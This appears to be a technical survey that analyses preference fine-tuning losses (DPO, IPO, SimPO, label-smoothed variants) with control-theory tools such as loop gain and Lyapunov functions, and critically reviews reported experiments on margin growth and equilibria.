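# Control-theoretic stability analysis of preference fine-tuning for language models

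## Preference losses and feedback loops: the background

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from pairs of responses. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, as judged by a person or another model. A loss function then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The best-known such loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 went through a DPO stage in 2025, though Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

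Control theory studies systems whose output returns to them as input, such as a heating system with a thermostat. Stability analysis determines whether such a system settles, how quickly, and how much more strongly it could react before it began to oscillate or diverge. The same questions apply to training, which makes repeated small corrections that each depend on the result of the one before. Little of the work combining control theory with language models has applied these questions to training losses. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work, most of which concerns language models that help engineers design controllers, methods for steering a trained model, and architectures based on state-space equations. Its coverage of training is a short passage on reinforcement learning, and it does not analyze DPO-style losses.

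### From preference pairs to a loss

Most preference losses start from the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If four raters in five prefer y₁, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If all of them prefer it, no finite difference is large enough.

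The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses. The reference policy π₀ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the policy, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

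Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

because maximising it amounts to minimising the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right. The normaliser Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x), and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel. What remains is a single quantity, the margin:

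Δ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

It measures, in nats (units of natural logarithm), how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference does. Multiplying by β gives the scaled margin z = βΔ, and the DPO loss for one pair is the negative log-likelihood of the observed preference:

L_DPO = −log σ(z).

Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin starts at zero. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference does not depend on the parameters, which gives the gradient

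∇L_DPO = −β σ(−z) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

A descent step along the bracket raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor βσ(−z) is the weight on each pair, where σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) is the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the wrong order. With β = 0.1, every pair begins with a weight of 0.05. The weight falls to about 0.012 at a margin of 20 nats and 0.0007 at 50 nats, while a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 20 nats has a weight of 0.088. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

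Two other losses recur throughout the literature. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected that Bradley-Terry rewards become infinite when preferences are unanimous. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed one. The resulting loss is a squared distance from a fixed target:

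L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2τ))².

The coefficient τ has the same role as β in the KL objective. A τ of 0.1 sets the target for Δ at 5 nats, and a larger τ, which regularises more strongly, moves the target closer to zero. IPO's gradient, 2(Δ − 1/(2τ))∇Δ, changes sign at the target, so gradient descent lowers Δ for a pair that has overshot.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference policy. Their argument was that DPO optimises a ratio to a reference that plays no part when the model generates text. In their experiments, only about half of the training pairs ended DPO with a higher average log-probability per token on the preferred response. SimPO works on that average directly. If n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens,

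L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ),

with γ > 0 a target for the gap. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β are not comparable with DPO's, because they multiply an average: on responses of 200 tokens, a SimPO β of 2 comes to 0.01 per nat of total log-probability. The word "target" is also a little misleading. When the scaled gap equals γ, the gradient's weight is β/2 and not zero, so the loss goes on falling as the gap widens further.

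### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

The quantity σ(−z) in the DPO gradient is what a control engineer would call an error signal. The label stands for a probability of one, the policy's current prediction is σ(z), and the difference sets the size of the correction. The corrected policy then has a new error. The simplest system of this kind is gradient descent on a quadratic, L(θ) = ½h(θ − θ*)², in which θ is a single parameter, θ* its best value and h the curvature. Each step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient h(θ − θ*). The error e = θ − θ* therefore obeys

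eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) eₜ.

The point θ* is an equilibrium, a state that the update leaves unchanged. The product ηh is the loop gain: how strongly an error, after one pass round the loop, changes the next error. The error shrinks as long as ηh stays between 0 and 2, and it flips sign at every step once ηh exceeds 1. The stability margin is the factor by which the loop gain could grow before the system stopped settling, here 2/(ηh). (It has nothing to do with the preference margin Δ.) For a curvature of 4 and a starting error of 1, four learning rates give these results:

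| Learning rate η | Loop gain ηh | Error multiplier | First four errors | Stability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1, −0.6, 0.36, −0.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 | 0.83 |

How fast a run settles is a poor guide to how much margin it has before becoming unstable. Runs with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4 settle at exactly the same speed, but the curvature could rise fivefold before the run at 0.1 became unstable, and by only a quarter before the run at 0.4 did.

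A Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases along every trajectory and is smallest at the equilibrium. Finding one proves stability without solving for the trajectory. In the example, e² is a Lyapunov function when ηh lies between 0 and 2, because each step multiplies it by (1 − ηh)², which is below one exactly in that range. Small enough gradient steps always reduce the training loss, but the loss qualifies as a Lyapunov function only if its minimum lies at an equilibrium. The loss for a single DPO pair, −log σ(z), has no minimum because it approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. A smoothly falling DPO loss therefore does not prove that the policy is converging.

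When several quantities change together, a matrix A replaces the multiplier, so that eₜ₊₁ = A eₜ, where e is now a list of errors. The eigenvalues of A, which may be complex, act as multipliers for particular combinations of the errors. An eigenvalue's magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and the system settles if every magnitude is below one. An eigenvalue with an angle of φ degrees produces an oscillation with a period of 360/φ steps. The multiplier −0.6 in the table has an angle of 180 degrees, so it oscillates with a period of two steps.

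Longer periods require memory, such as momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to the current one. With a momentum coefficient of 0.81 and ηh = 0.91, the error in the quadratic example follows eₜ₊₁ = 0.9eₜ − 0.81eₜ₋₁. The eigenvalues have size 0.9 and angles of plus and minus 60 degrees. Starting from 1 and 0.9, the errors run 1, 0.9, 0, −0.73, −0.66, 0, 0.53. They complete one cycle in six steps, and the swing shrinks to a little over half its original size.

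Plain gradient descent near the minimum of a fixed loss cannot produce such a cycle. Its matrix is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. H is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the only possible oscillation is the two-step flip. A slower oscillation in a training run points to momentum, a reference or data source that lags behind the policy, a controller, or an outside periodic influence such as the order of the data. For a real network, h is replaced by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H. Optimizers such as Adam change the limit again by rescaling the gradient.

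### Three loops that are easy to confuse

The loop in the quadratic example is the optimizer acting on the parameters, and it closes once per training step. In DPO, the loop acts through the margin Δ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives that one step of stochastic gradient descent on a single pair moves Δ by roughly ηβσ(−βΔ)g², where g is the length of the margin's gradient in parameter space. The data, reference model and β stay fixed, so the loss surface does not change.

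A controller that adjusts β is a separate feedback loop that has to be added to training. It measures a quantity such as the KL divergence, compares it with a target, and raises or lowers β with its own step size, κ, which is unrelated to η. The practice comes from reinforcement learning. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO, the standard algorithm of RLHF, and used an adaptive coefficient to target an average KL divergence of 6.0 nats per token. They describe the PPO update as a discrete-time feedback loop that joins reward, KL divergence and the ratio of new to old probabilities. DPO in its original form has no such controller because its β is constant, though β still influences how far the policy moves by shaping the loss surface. Lambert likewise writes that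 the data and the chosen β fix DPO's final KL distance in advance, while some reinforcement learning runs adjust their coefficient during training.

The slowest loop runs through the policy's own output. Offline DPO lacks this loop because the preference pairs and the reference policy are fixed before training. It appears when developers sample new responses from the current policy, collect preferences on them and train again, or when they replace the reference with a recent copy or a running average of the policy. Changes in the policy then change the loss surface. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) encounters a small version of this problem. Its method adds a per-pair offset to DPO that in theory depends on the optimal policy. Computing the offset from the policy being trained would make the objective non-stationary, so the method uses the reference policy's probabilities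 instead.

Preference fine-tuning forms a closed loop only when the policy being trained affects its own training data. In one set of SimPO experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt and a scoring model pick the best and the worst. They did this in a single pass, so the loop stayed open even though the model was trained on its own responses. Closing the loop changes the kind of equilibrium involved. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a result that minimising the IPO loss on online preference data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. This equilibrium is roughly a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

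Confusing one feedback loop with another leads to the wrong remedies. A smaller learning rate helps stabilize the optimizer, but it may not stop a cycle between training rounds if each round runs long enough to reach its own optimum. Loose analogies can cause the same confusion. Nosrati and colleagues compare RLHF to a control loop in which reinforcement learning is the controller, the language model is the system it regulates, and human judgements provide the signal. That analogy fits when people keep judging new outputs. In offline DPO, all the judgements are collected before training starts, so the only feedback during training comes through the gradient.

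### Five kinds of failure

The failure most particular to DPO is that the margin can grow without limit. If every label on a pair favours the same response, the weight βσ(−z) never reaches zero, so no finite margin is an equilibrium. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. A handful of labels can easily agree by chance, even when the true preference is 80 per cent. The growth is slow, though, and in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive a logarithmic rate for DPO, whereas IPO converges.

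Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response while the margin grows, which is possible because the margin Δ is a difference. Suppose the preferred response drops from a probability of 0.3 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.01. The margin has risen by 1.9 nats and the loss has improved, but 89 per cent of the probability now belongs to responses that have no label. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, say the effect occurs over a whole dataset when training reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred responses lower than at the start. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to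 0.01 at its lowest, and forms of "Yes" were among the responses that became more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both responses fell in ordinary DPO training of Pythia-410M, another small model, even as the separation between them improved.

Entropy collapse means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few responses. It often accompanies margin growth, but neither implies the other, since a policy can reduce the probability of one rejected response to zero and still spread the rest widely. The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who gave DPO three possible responses and one comparison for each pair, consistent with a strict ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. The policy learned to always choose the top response at every regularisation strength they tried, whereas with IPO it stayed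 near the reference when regularisation was strong. A language model has vastly more possible responses and trains for far fewer steps per pair, so the experiment shows the policy DPO tends toward but doesn't show how close a real run gets to it.

Oscillation between rounds comes from the feedback loop through the policy's own output. Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and each round trains the policy to beat its predecessor. A policy that answers b will move to a, then to c, then back to b. The eigenvalue for this cycle has magnitude one and an angle of 120 degrees, so the oscillation neither grows nor dies out. Each round can look healthy, with a falling loss and a growing margin, and the cycle is visible only when rounds are compared.

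Step-to-step instability, the failure in the bottom row of the table, occurs when the optimizer's loop gain is so high that corrections overshoot by more than the original error. The loss then jumps or climbs from one step to the next. Spikes can also have other causes. Haque and colleagues saw probability ratios above a million in the first steps of PPO on models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They traced these ratios to rounding in a 16-bit number format, and computing in 32 bits removed the problem. Ordinary variation between batches also makes the loss fluctuate, even in a stable run.

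Researchers use "divergence" for both unlimited margin growth and step-to-step instability, although the two behave in nearly opposite ways. In an unstable run, an equilibrium may well exist, but the updates move the parameters away from it at a growing rate. The loss rises, and a smaller learning rate can fix the problem. When the margin grows without limit, there is no equilibrium. The loss on a pair falls from 0.69 at z = 0 to 0.13 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5, the movement slows down, and a smaller learning rate only delays the growth. Stopping the growth requires ending training early, using a different loss, or having labels that sometimes disagree.

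## The view that the shape of the loss decides whether training settles

The margin of a preference pair can settle only at a value where training no longer changes it, either because the updates vanish or because opposing updates cancel. Whether such a value exists depends on the shape of the loss and on the labels. Xu and colleagues reduce the question to one differential equation for the margin, which they solve exactly for DPO and IPO.

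### One equation for the margin

Their model can give only two responses to a prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, and has one adjustable score for each. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the margin Δ is the difference between the scores minus a constant from the reference. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the preferred score by ηβσ(−βΔ) and lowers the rejected one by the same amount, which moves the margin by 2ηβσ(−βΔ). If the steps are small, one can treat time as continuous. Letting t advance by 2η at each step gives

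dΔ/dt = βσ(−βΔ).

The right-hand side is the weight on the pair in the DPO gradient, which never reaches zero. With u = exp(βΔ), the equation becomes du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), and its solution from a starting margin of zero is

u + log u = β²t + 1.

When u is large, log u is small compared with u, so Δ ≈ (1/β) log(β²t). At β = 0.1, training ten times as long adds about 23 nats to Δ.

For IPO, Xu and colleagues write the loss as (τΔ − ½)² and obtain

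dΔ/dt = τ − 2τ²Δ, so that Δ(t) = 1/(2τ) + (Δ(0) − 1/(2τ)) · exp(−2τ²t).

The margin approaches its target of 1/(2τ) exponentially. The rate 2τ² belongs to this way of writing the loss. The form (Δ − 1/(2τ))² has the same equilibrium but a rate of 2, which at τ = 0.1 is a hundred times faster. With β = τ = 0.1 and margins that start at zero, the two solutions run as follows:

| Time t | DPO margin (nats) | DPO loss | IPO margin (nats) |
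|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.11 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

Up to t = 100 the methods are hard to tell apart.

The squared distance to IPO's target, V = (Δ − 1/(2τ))², is a Lyapunov function for IPO. Along a trajectory, dV/dt = −4τ²V, which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. V is also the IPO loss up to a constant factor, so for a single pair, when the IPO loss falls, the margin is approaching its target. With finite steps, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4ητ², so the loop gain is 4ητ².

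The DPO loss also falls along every trajectory, at the rate dL/dt = −(βσ(−βΔ))², and for large t the loss is close to 1/(β²t). But the margin has no equilibrium, so it has no Lyapunov function. For example, the squared distance to any fixed margin grows once the trajectory passes that margin.

SimPO's offset γ does not create an equilibrium either. A loss that becomes exactly zero at a finite margin stops the margin's growth. Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, study such losses for linear classifiers. One of them is (1 − z)²/4 for margins z between −1 and 1 and zero for larger z. They prove that gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small loss at any fixed learning rate when some linear classifier can get every example right. For this loss, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of s grows like s^(−1/2),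 compared with 1/s in the classical analysis of smooth convex losses. Every z above 1 is an equilibrium, so a margin that overshoots 1 stays where it lands, whereas IPO pulls an overshooting margin back.

### A direction can settle while the margins grow

A real model trains on many pairs through shared parameters, and the nearest well-understood case is logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed it for linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector w\* gives every example a positive score. Moving along w\* then reduces the loss on every example, wherever the current weights are. The gradient therefore cannot vanish at any finite point, and there is no equilibrium. With a small enough learning rate, the weights follow

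w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of w grows without limit, but its direction converges to that of ŵ, known as the maximum-margin direction. The reason is that the logistic loss has an exponential tail, so the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate the gradient. The loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps.

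Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend this result to DPO. They replace the network with its linear (tangent-kernel) approximation around the starting parameters. Each pair's scaled margin becomes the inner product of the parameter change with a fixed vector, the gradient of the scaled margin at the starting parameters. DPO is then logistic regression on these vectors. If some parameter change raises every margin at once, the parameter change made by training converges in direction and grows in size. Such a change exists when the vectors are linearly independent, which is possible whenever the model has at least as many parameters as there are pairs.

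Sasaki and Sato tested for the predicted concentration on hard pairs by adding up each pair's weight σ(−z) over training. On 1,000 pairs, the 10 per cent with the largest totals held about 11 per cent of the weight after one epoch in two GPT-2 models, and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 epochs. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, their share rose from about 11 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent within three epochs. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for the limiting direction, since σ(−z) shrinks on learned pairs in any DPO run that makes progress. Sasaki and Sato also caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

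Convergence in direction is less useful for a language model than for a classifier, because doubling a policy's margins changes the probabilities with which it samples responses, while doubling a linear classifier's weights leaves its decisions unchanged.

### Disagreement between labels as a restoring push

Suppose a share ε of the labels on a pair, less than half, point the wrong way. Xu and colleagues average the pushes from correct and flipped labels:

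dΔ/dt = (1 − ε)βσ(−βΔ) − εβσ(βΔ) = β[(1 − ε) − σ(βΔ)].

The bracket is the share of labels that favour y⁺ minus the policy's current prediction of it. It is zero when the two agree, at

Δ\* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

The right-hand side falls as Δ rises, so this equilibrium is unique and stable. At β = 0.1, it lies at 29 nats when 5 per cent of labels are flipped, 22 nats at 10 per cent and 14 nats at 20 per cent. IPO has an equilibrium even without flips. Flips move it from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ) but do not change the rate of approach.

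DPO can have a finite equilibrium even without mislabelling. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same optimum in general form, where the scaled margin tends to log(q/(1 − q)) and q is the probability that an observed label favours the first response. If people prefer y⁺ four times in five and no labels are flipped, the equilibrium margin is 13.9 nats for β = 0.1. Flipping a tenth of those labels lowers q to 0.74 and the equilibrium to 10.5 nats. Label errors therefore keep the margin finite but also shift it away from the value that matches people's actual preferences.

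Label smoothing produces the same equation by design. It replaces the DPO loss with −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z), which gives the opposite preference a small weight ε in every pair. This version is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives a form that replaces 1 − ε with a separate preference probability for each pair.

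Smoothing and flipping are equivalent only if each pair receives both labels in the stated proportions. When a dataset contains one label per pair, a flipped pair has only the wrong label, and a model with enough parameters can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. The data are then separable again, so by the result of Soudry and colleagues there is no finite equilibrium. Flipped labels therefore limit margins only while the model cannot separate the flipped pairs from the rest. Smoothing does not have this limitation because it includes both labels in the loss for every pair.

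Xu and colleagues describe the change at ε = 0 as a phase transition, which is true of the final state but not of a run of ordinary length. Near the equilibrium, the error decays at a rate of β²ε(1 − ε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it takes about 10,000 units of time to shrink by a factor of e, compared with 50 for IPO at τ = 0.1. Until the margin gets close to Δ\*, a run with 1 per cent smoothing looks much like one with none.

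Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, proves a convergence rate for losses of this type. For a single pair, the ADPO loss is log(1 + eᶻ) − qz, where q is a target probability and the paper's temperature corresponds to 1/β. Its derivative is σ(z) − q, so setting q = 1 − ε gives label smoothing. The theorem for a fixed reference, which Wang calls an anchor, has these assumptions:

- The target q lies strictly between 0 and 1.
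- The predicted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ for some δ > 0.
- The learning rate is at most 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss.

Each gradient step then multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most 1 − ηδ(1 − δ). With a target of 0.95 (δ = 0.05) and a learning rate of 4, every step removes at least 19 per cent of the gap. Raising the target to 0.99 lowers this guarantee to 4 per cent. With a hard label (q = 1), there is no such guarantee because the minimum moves to infinity.

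The theorem concerns descent on the log-probabilities, whereas real training changes them only through the network's weights. Wang gives 1/4 as the largest curvature, which is right for the scalar z. If the two responses have separate scores, the largest curvature is 1/2, and a learning rate of 4 then gives a loop gain of 2, which is the stability limit.

Wang proves less for a moving reference. The loss falls between updates of the reference, but it need not fall across an update, because the update changes the quantity that the loss measures. Wang adds that the policy stays in a region around its predecessor, which limits each move but not their sum. If training replaces the reference with the policy each time the policy converges, the margin restarts at zero and climbs to the same equilibrium. With q = 0.95 and β = 0.1, each round therefore adds another 29 nats to the margin relative to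 the original model.

Wang tested ADPO on simulated robots and synthetic ranking tasks, not on language models. The ranking networks had 8,000 to 260,000 parameters. In the pairwise ranking tests with a reference, soft targets gave the best item a higher probability than hard labels did in nine of twelve noisy settings, by at most 0.05. The main reported gains, of 12 to 93 per cent over "standard DPO", are weak evidence about DPO itself, because that baseline leaves out the reference policy. In a separate comparison, a moving reference did better than a fixed one in three of four settings, although the fixed one has the stronger guarantee.

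### Measured margins and benchmark scores

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems, with β and τ both set to 0.1. They used the AdamW optimizer and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After 2,000 steps, DPO's margin had reached 1540 nats, while IPO's fluctuated around its predicted value of 5. On six other models, DPO's margins ended between 204 and 629 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2.

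Changing τ tests the IPO formula more closely. For predicted equilibria of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 nats, the measured margins were 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9. The average error is 33 per cent, and the last margin rose when it was predicted to fall. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to measurement noise around a very small target.

They ran two sets of experiments on labels that disagree. One flipped labels in DPO. The other smoothed labels in SimPO, a combination they call TPO-S, and trained on 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table compares the final margins with the formula, first with β = 0.1 and then with β/4.4, a value they fitted to the DPO run without flips.

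| Share ε | Formula, β = 0.1 | Formula, β/4.4 | DPO with flipped labels | TPO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 202 | – | 1605 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 153 | – | 1264 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 | 832 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 | 341 |

The flipped-label results are the best quantitative evidence for the theory. With one fitted number, the theory reproduces three margins to within about 12 per cent, whereas the run without flips ended at 1041 nats. On the full mathematics dataset, the fitted value is β/1.9, which predicts a margin of 42 nats with 10 per cent of labels flipped. The measured margin was 44 nats.

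There are two reasons for caution. First, across four random seeds, DPO runs without flips had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2219 nats after 1,000 steps, so an unlucky clean run can end up close to a noisy one. Second, the fitted coefficient lacks a derivation. Xu and colleagues define it as a factor that multiplies σ(−βΔ) and leave the β inside the sigmoid unchanged. This changes how fast the margin moves but not its equilibrium. Getting 130, 97 and 61 also requires replacing β with β/4.4 inside the sigmoid.

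The TPO-S margins do not fit the formula. Xu and colleagues say they are 25 to 35 times the predicted values, although the ratios in the table range from about 21 to 36, and attribute the discrepancy to a much smaller effective β on the larger dataset. Another possible explanation is a difference in units. The TPO-S loss uses average log-probabilities per token, so its equilibrium of 29 nats is a margin per token, or nearly 6,000 nats in total for responses of 200 tokens. If the reported margins are totals, as the paper's definition of Δ implies, the run at 832 nats was still far below its equilibrium.

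The steady decrease in margin with ε also does not show that the margins had settled. A larger ε weakens the upward push at every margin, so runs with a larger ε should have smaller margins at any point in training, whether or not the margins ever stop growing. Comparison with plain SimPO, which has no equilibrium, does not show settling either, because its margin is given only as above 500 and still growing, and three of the smoothed runs also have margins above 500.

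On IFEval, a benchmark that checks mechanically whether a model follows instructions, TPO-S had the highest average on all three models tested. Each score is the mean over five seeds, and the p-value compares TPO-S with SimPO.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SimPO | TPO-S | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.6 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 0.047 |
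| Ministral-3-8B | 71.9 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 0.013 |

Only the result on Ministral would survive a standard correction for three comparisons, so Xu and colleagues present TPO-S as a usable setting and not as a new best method. The rest of the table gives little support to the idea that a finite equilibrium improves a model. IPO has the firmest equilibrium but scores below DPO on every model. Adding smoothing to DPO lowers its score each time, by about one point on average. Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that the frozen reference already bounds DPO's margin, but that contradicts their own theorem. Within TPO-S, preference accuracy stayed between 49 and 52 per cent at every ε. The margin may also be able to settle while the probability of the preferred response falls, which cannot be seen from the margin equation.

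### Whether DPO's margin grows logarithmically

The margin of 1540 that supports the contrast with IPO is far larger than the logarithmic law predicts. At β = 0.1 it corresponds to z = 154, where the gradient factor σ(−z) is about e^(−154), or 10^(−67). By the solution above, gradient flow would take a time of about 10^69 to reach this margin, but 2,000 steps at the experiment's peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ advance t by only 0.08. A large network moves faster than the two-score model because its margin depends on many parameters, but even a margin gradient of length 1,000 speeds it up by a factor of less than a million. Using the fitted β/4.4 does not explain the margin either, since the gradient factor is still about 10^(−15).

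The spread in margins between seeds supports the same conclusion. Under a logarithmic law, speeding up a run by a factor of c adds only (1/β) log c to its margin. A difference in speed could explain margins of 152 and 2219 only if one run were e^207 times as fast as the other.

In a smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues, with two responses per prompt and 20 pairs, DPO's margin was 11.1 nats at step 50 and 156 at step 300. With the time scale set from the first value, the exact solution predicts only 28 nats at step 300, or 35 if the learning rate warmed up over the first 50 steps. In runs with four or more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases out of three. Each fit had only six points, and Xu and colleagues call this evidence consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive.

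Their main defence is that the experiments did not use gradient flow. Adam, the basis of AdamW, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues treat this as multiplying the gradient by a positive matrix P. For an isolated pair with margin gradient v, the equation becomes

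dΔ/dt = (vᵀPv) · βσ(−βΔ).

The new factor is always positive, so it changes how fast the margin moves but not where it stops. The authors conclude that Adam preserves the difference between bounded and unbounded margins, but not the growth rate per training step. This is weaker than the claim in the main text that Adam preserves the functional form of each trajectory.

The argument about equilibria is sound for one pair, but it does not explain a margin of 1540. The small constant in Adam's denominator is usually 10⁻⁸, so P can enlarge a gradient by at most 10⁸. With that maximum, a margin gradient of length 1,000, and 2,000 steps at the peak learning rate, the equation gives a margin of about 240 nats, so an isolated pair cannot reach 1540 with or without Adam.

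The remaining growth probably came from other pairs. Xu and colleagues report an average gradient norm of about 20 over the 2,000 steps, which is impossible if every pair has a factor near e^(−154) for much of the run. Some pairs evidently still had large errors, and the updates that corrected them also moved the margins of pairs the model had already learned. As long as gradients stay well above the small constant, the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, so a margin that most steps increase can grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This influence between pairs can have either sign and can shift an equilibrium, so it is not a positive rescaling, as the appendix acknowledges.

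Results on separable data also count against treating Adam as a change of time scale once there are many pairs, since such a change would alter only the speed along the path. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam drives the loss of a linear classifier to zero but heads for a different direction from gradient descent, which maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), that result holds when the small constant in Adam's denominator is absent, and a fixed positive constant eventually restores gradient descent's direction. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that for a broad class of networks under full-batch Adam, the long-run rate at which the loss falls depends on the averaging parameter for squared gradients and hardly at all on the learning-rate schedule. In gradient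 flow, the schedule sets the time scale, so it would strongly affect that rate.

The view's prediction about which losses push the margin back down still stands. For an isolated pair with a hard label, DPO and SimPO never do this, while IPO and smoothed losses do it once the margin passes a known value. The large gap between DPO and IPO on all seven models agrees with this prediction, as does the proof that Adam still drives the loss to zero on separable data. Shared parameters make the location of an equilibrium less certain, and these experiments don't support the logarithmic rate well. In a DPO run without an equilibrium, the final margin depends on how far the optimizer has moved the parameters by the time training ends.

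## The view that β and the learning rate act as one gain

How far an optimizer moves a DPO policy depends on both β and the learning rate. A smaller β weakens the KL penalty, which should let the policy move further, but it also shrinks every gradient of the DPO loss. Kruzhilov shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the second effect can outweigh the first. At a fixed learning rate, a policy trained with a very small β hardly moves from the reference policy.

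### How β enters the update

One step of plain gradient descent changes one pair's margin Δ by roughly ηβσ(−βΔ)g², where g is, as before, the length of the margin's gradient. While βΔ is small, σ(−βΔ) is close to one half, so halving β slows Δ about as much as halving η. The loss, however, depends only on the scaled margin z = βΔ, which changes by roughly ηβ²σ(−z)g² per step. The gain is therefore ηβ for the policy but ηβ² for the loss.

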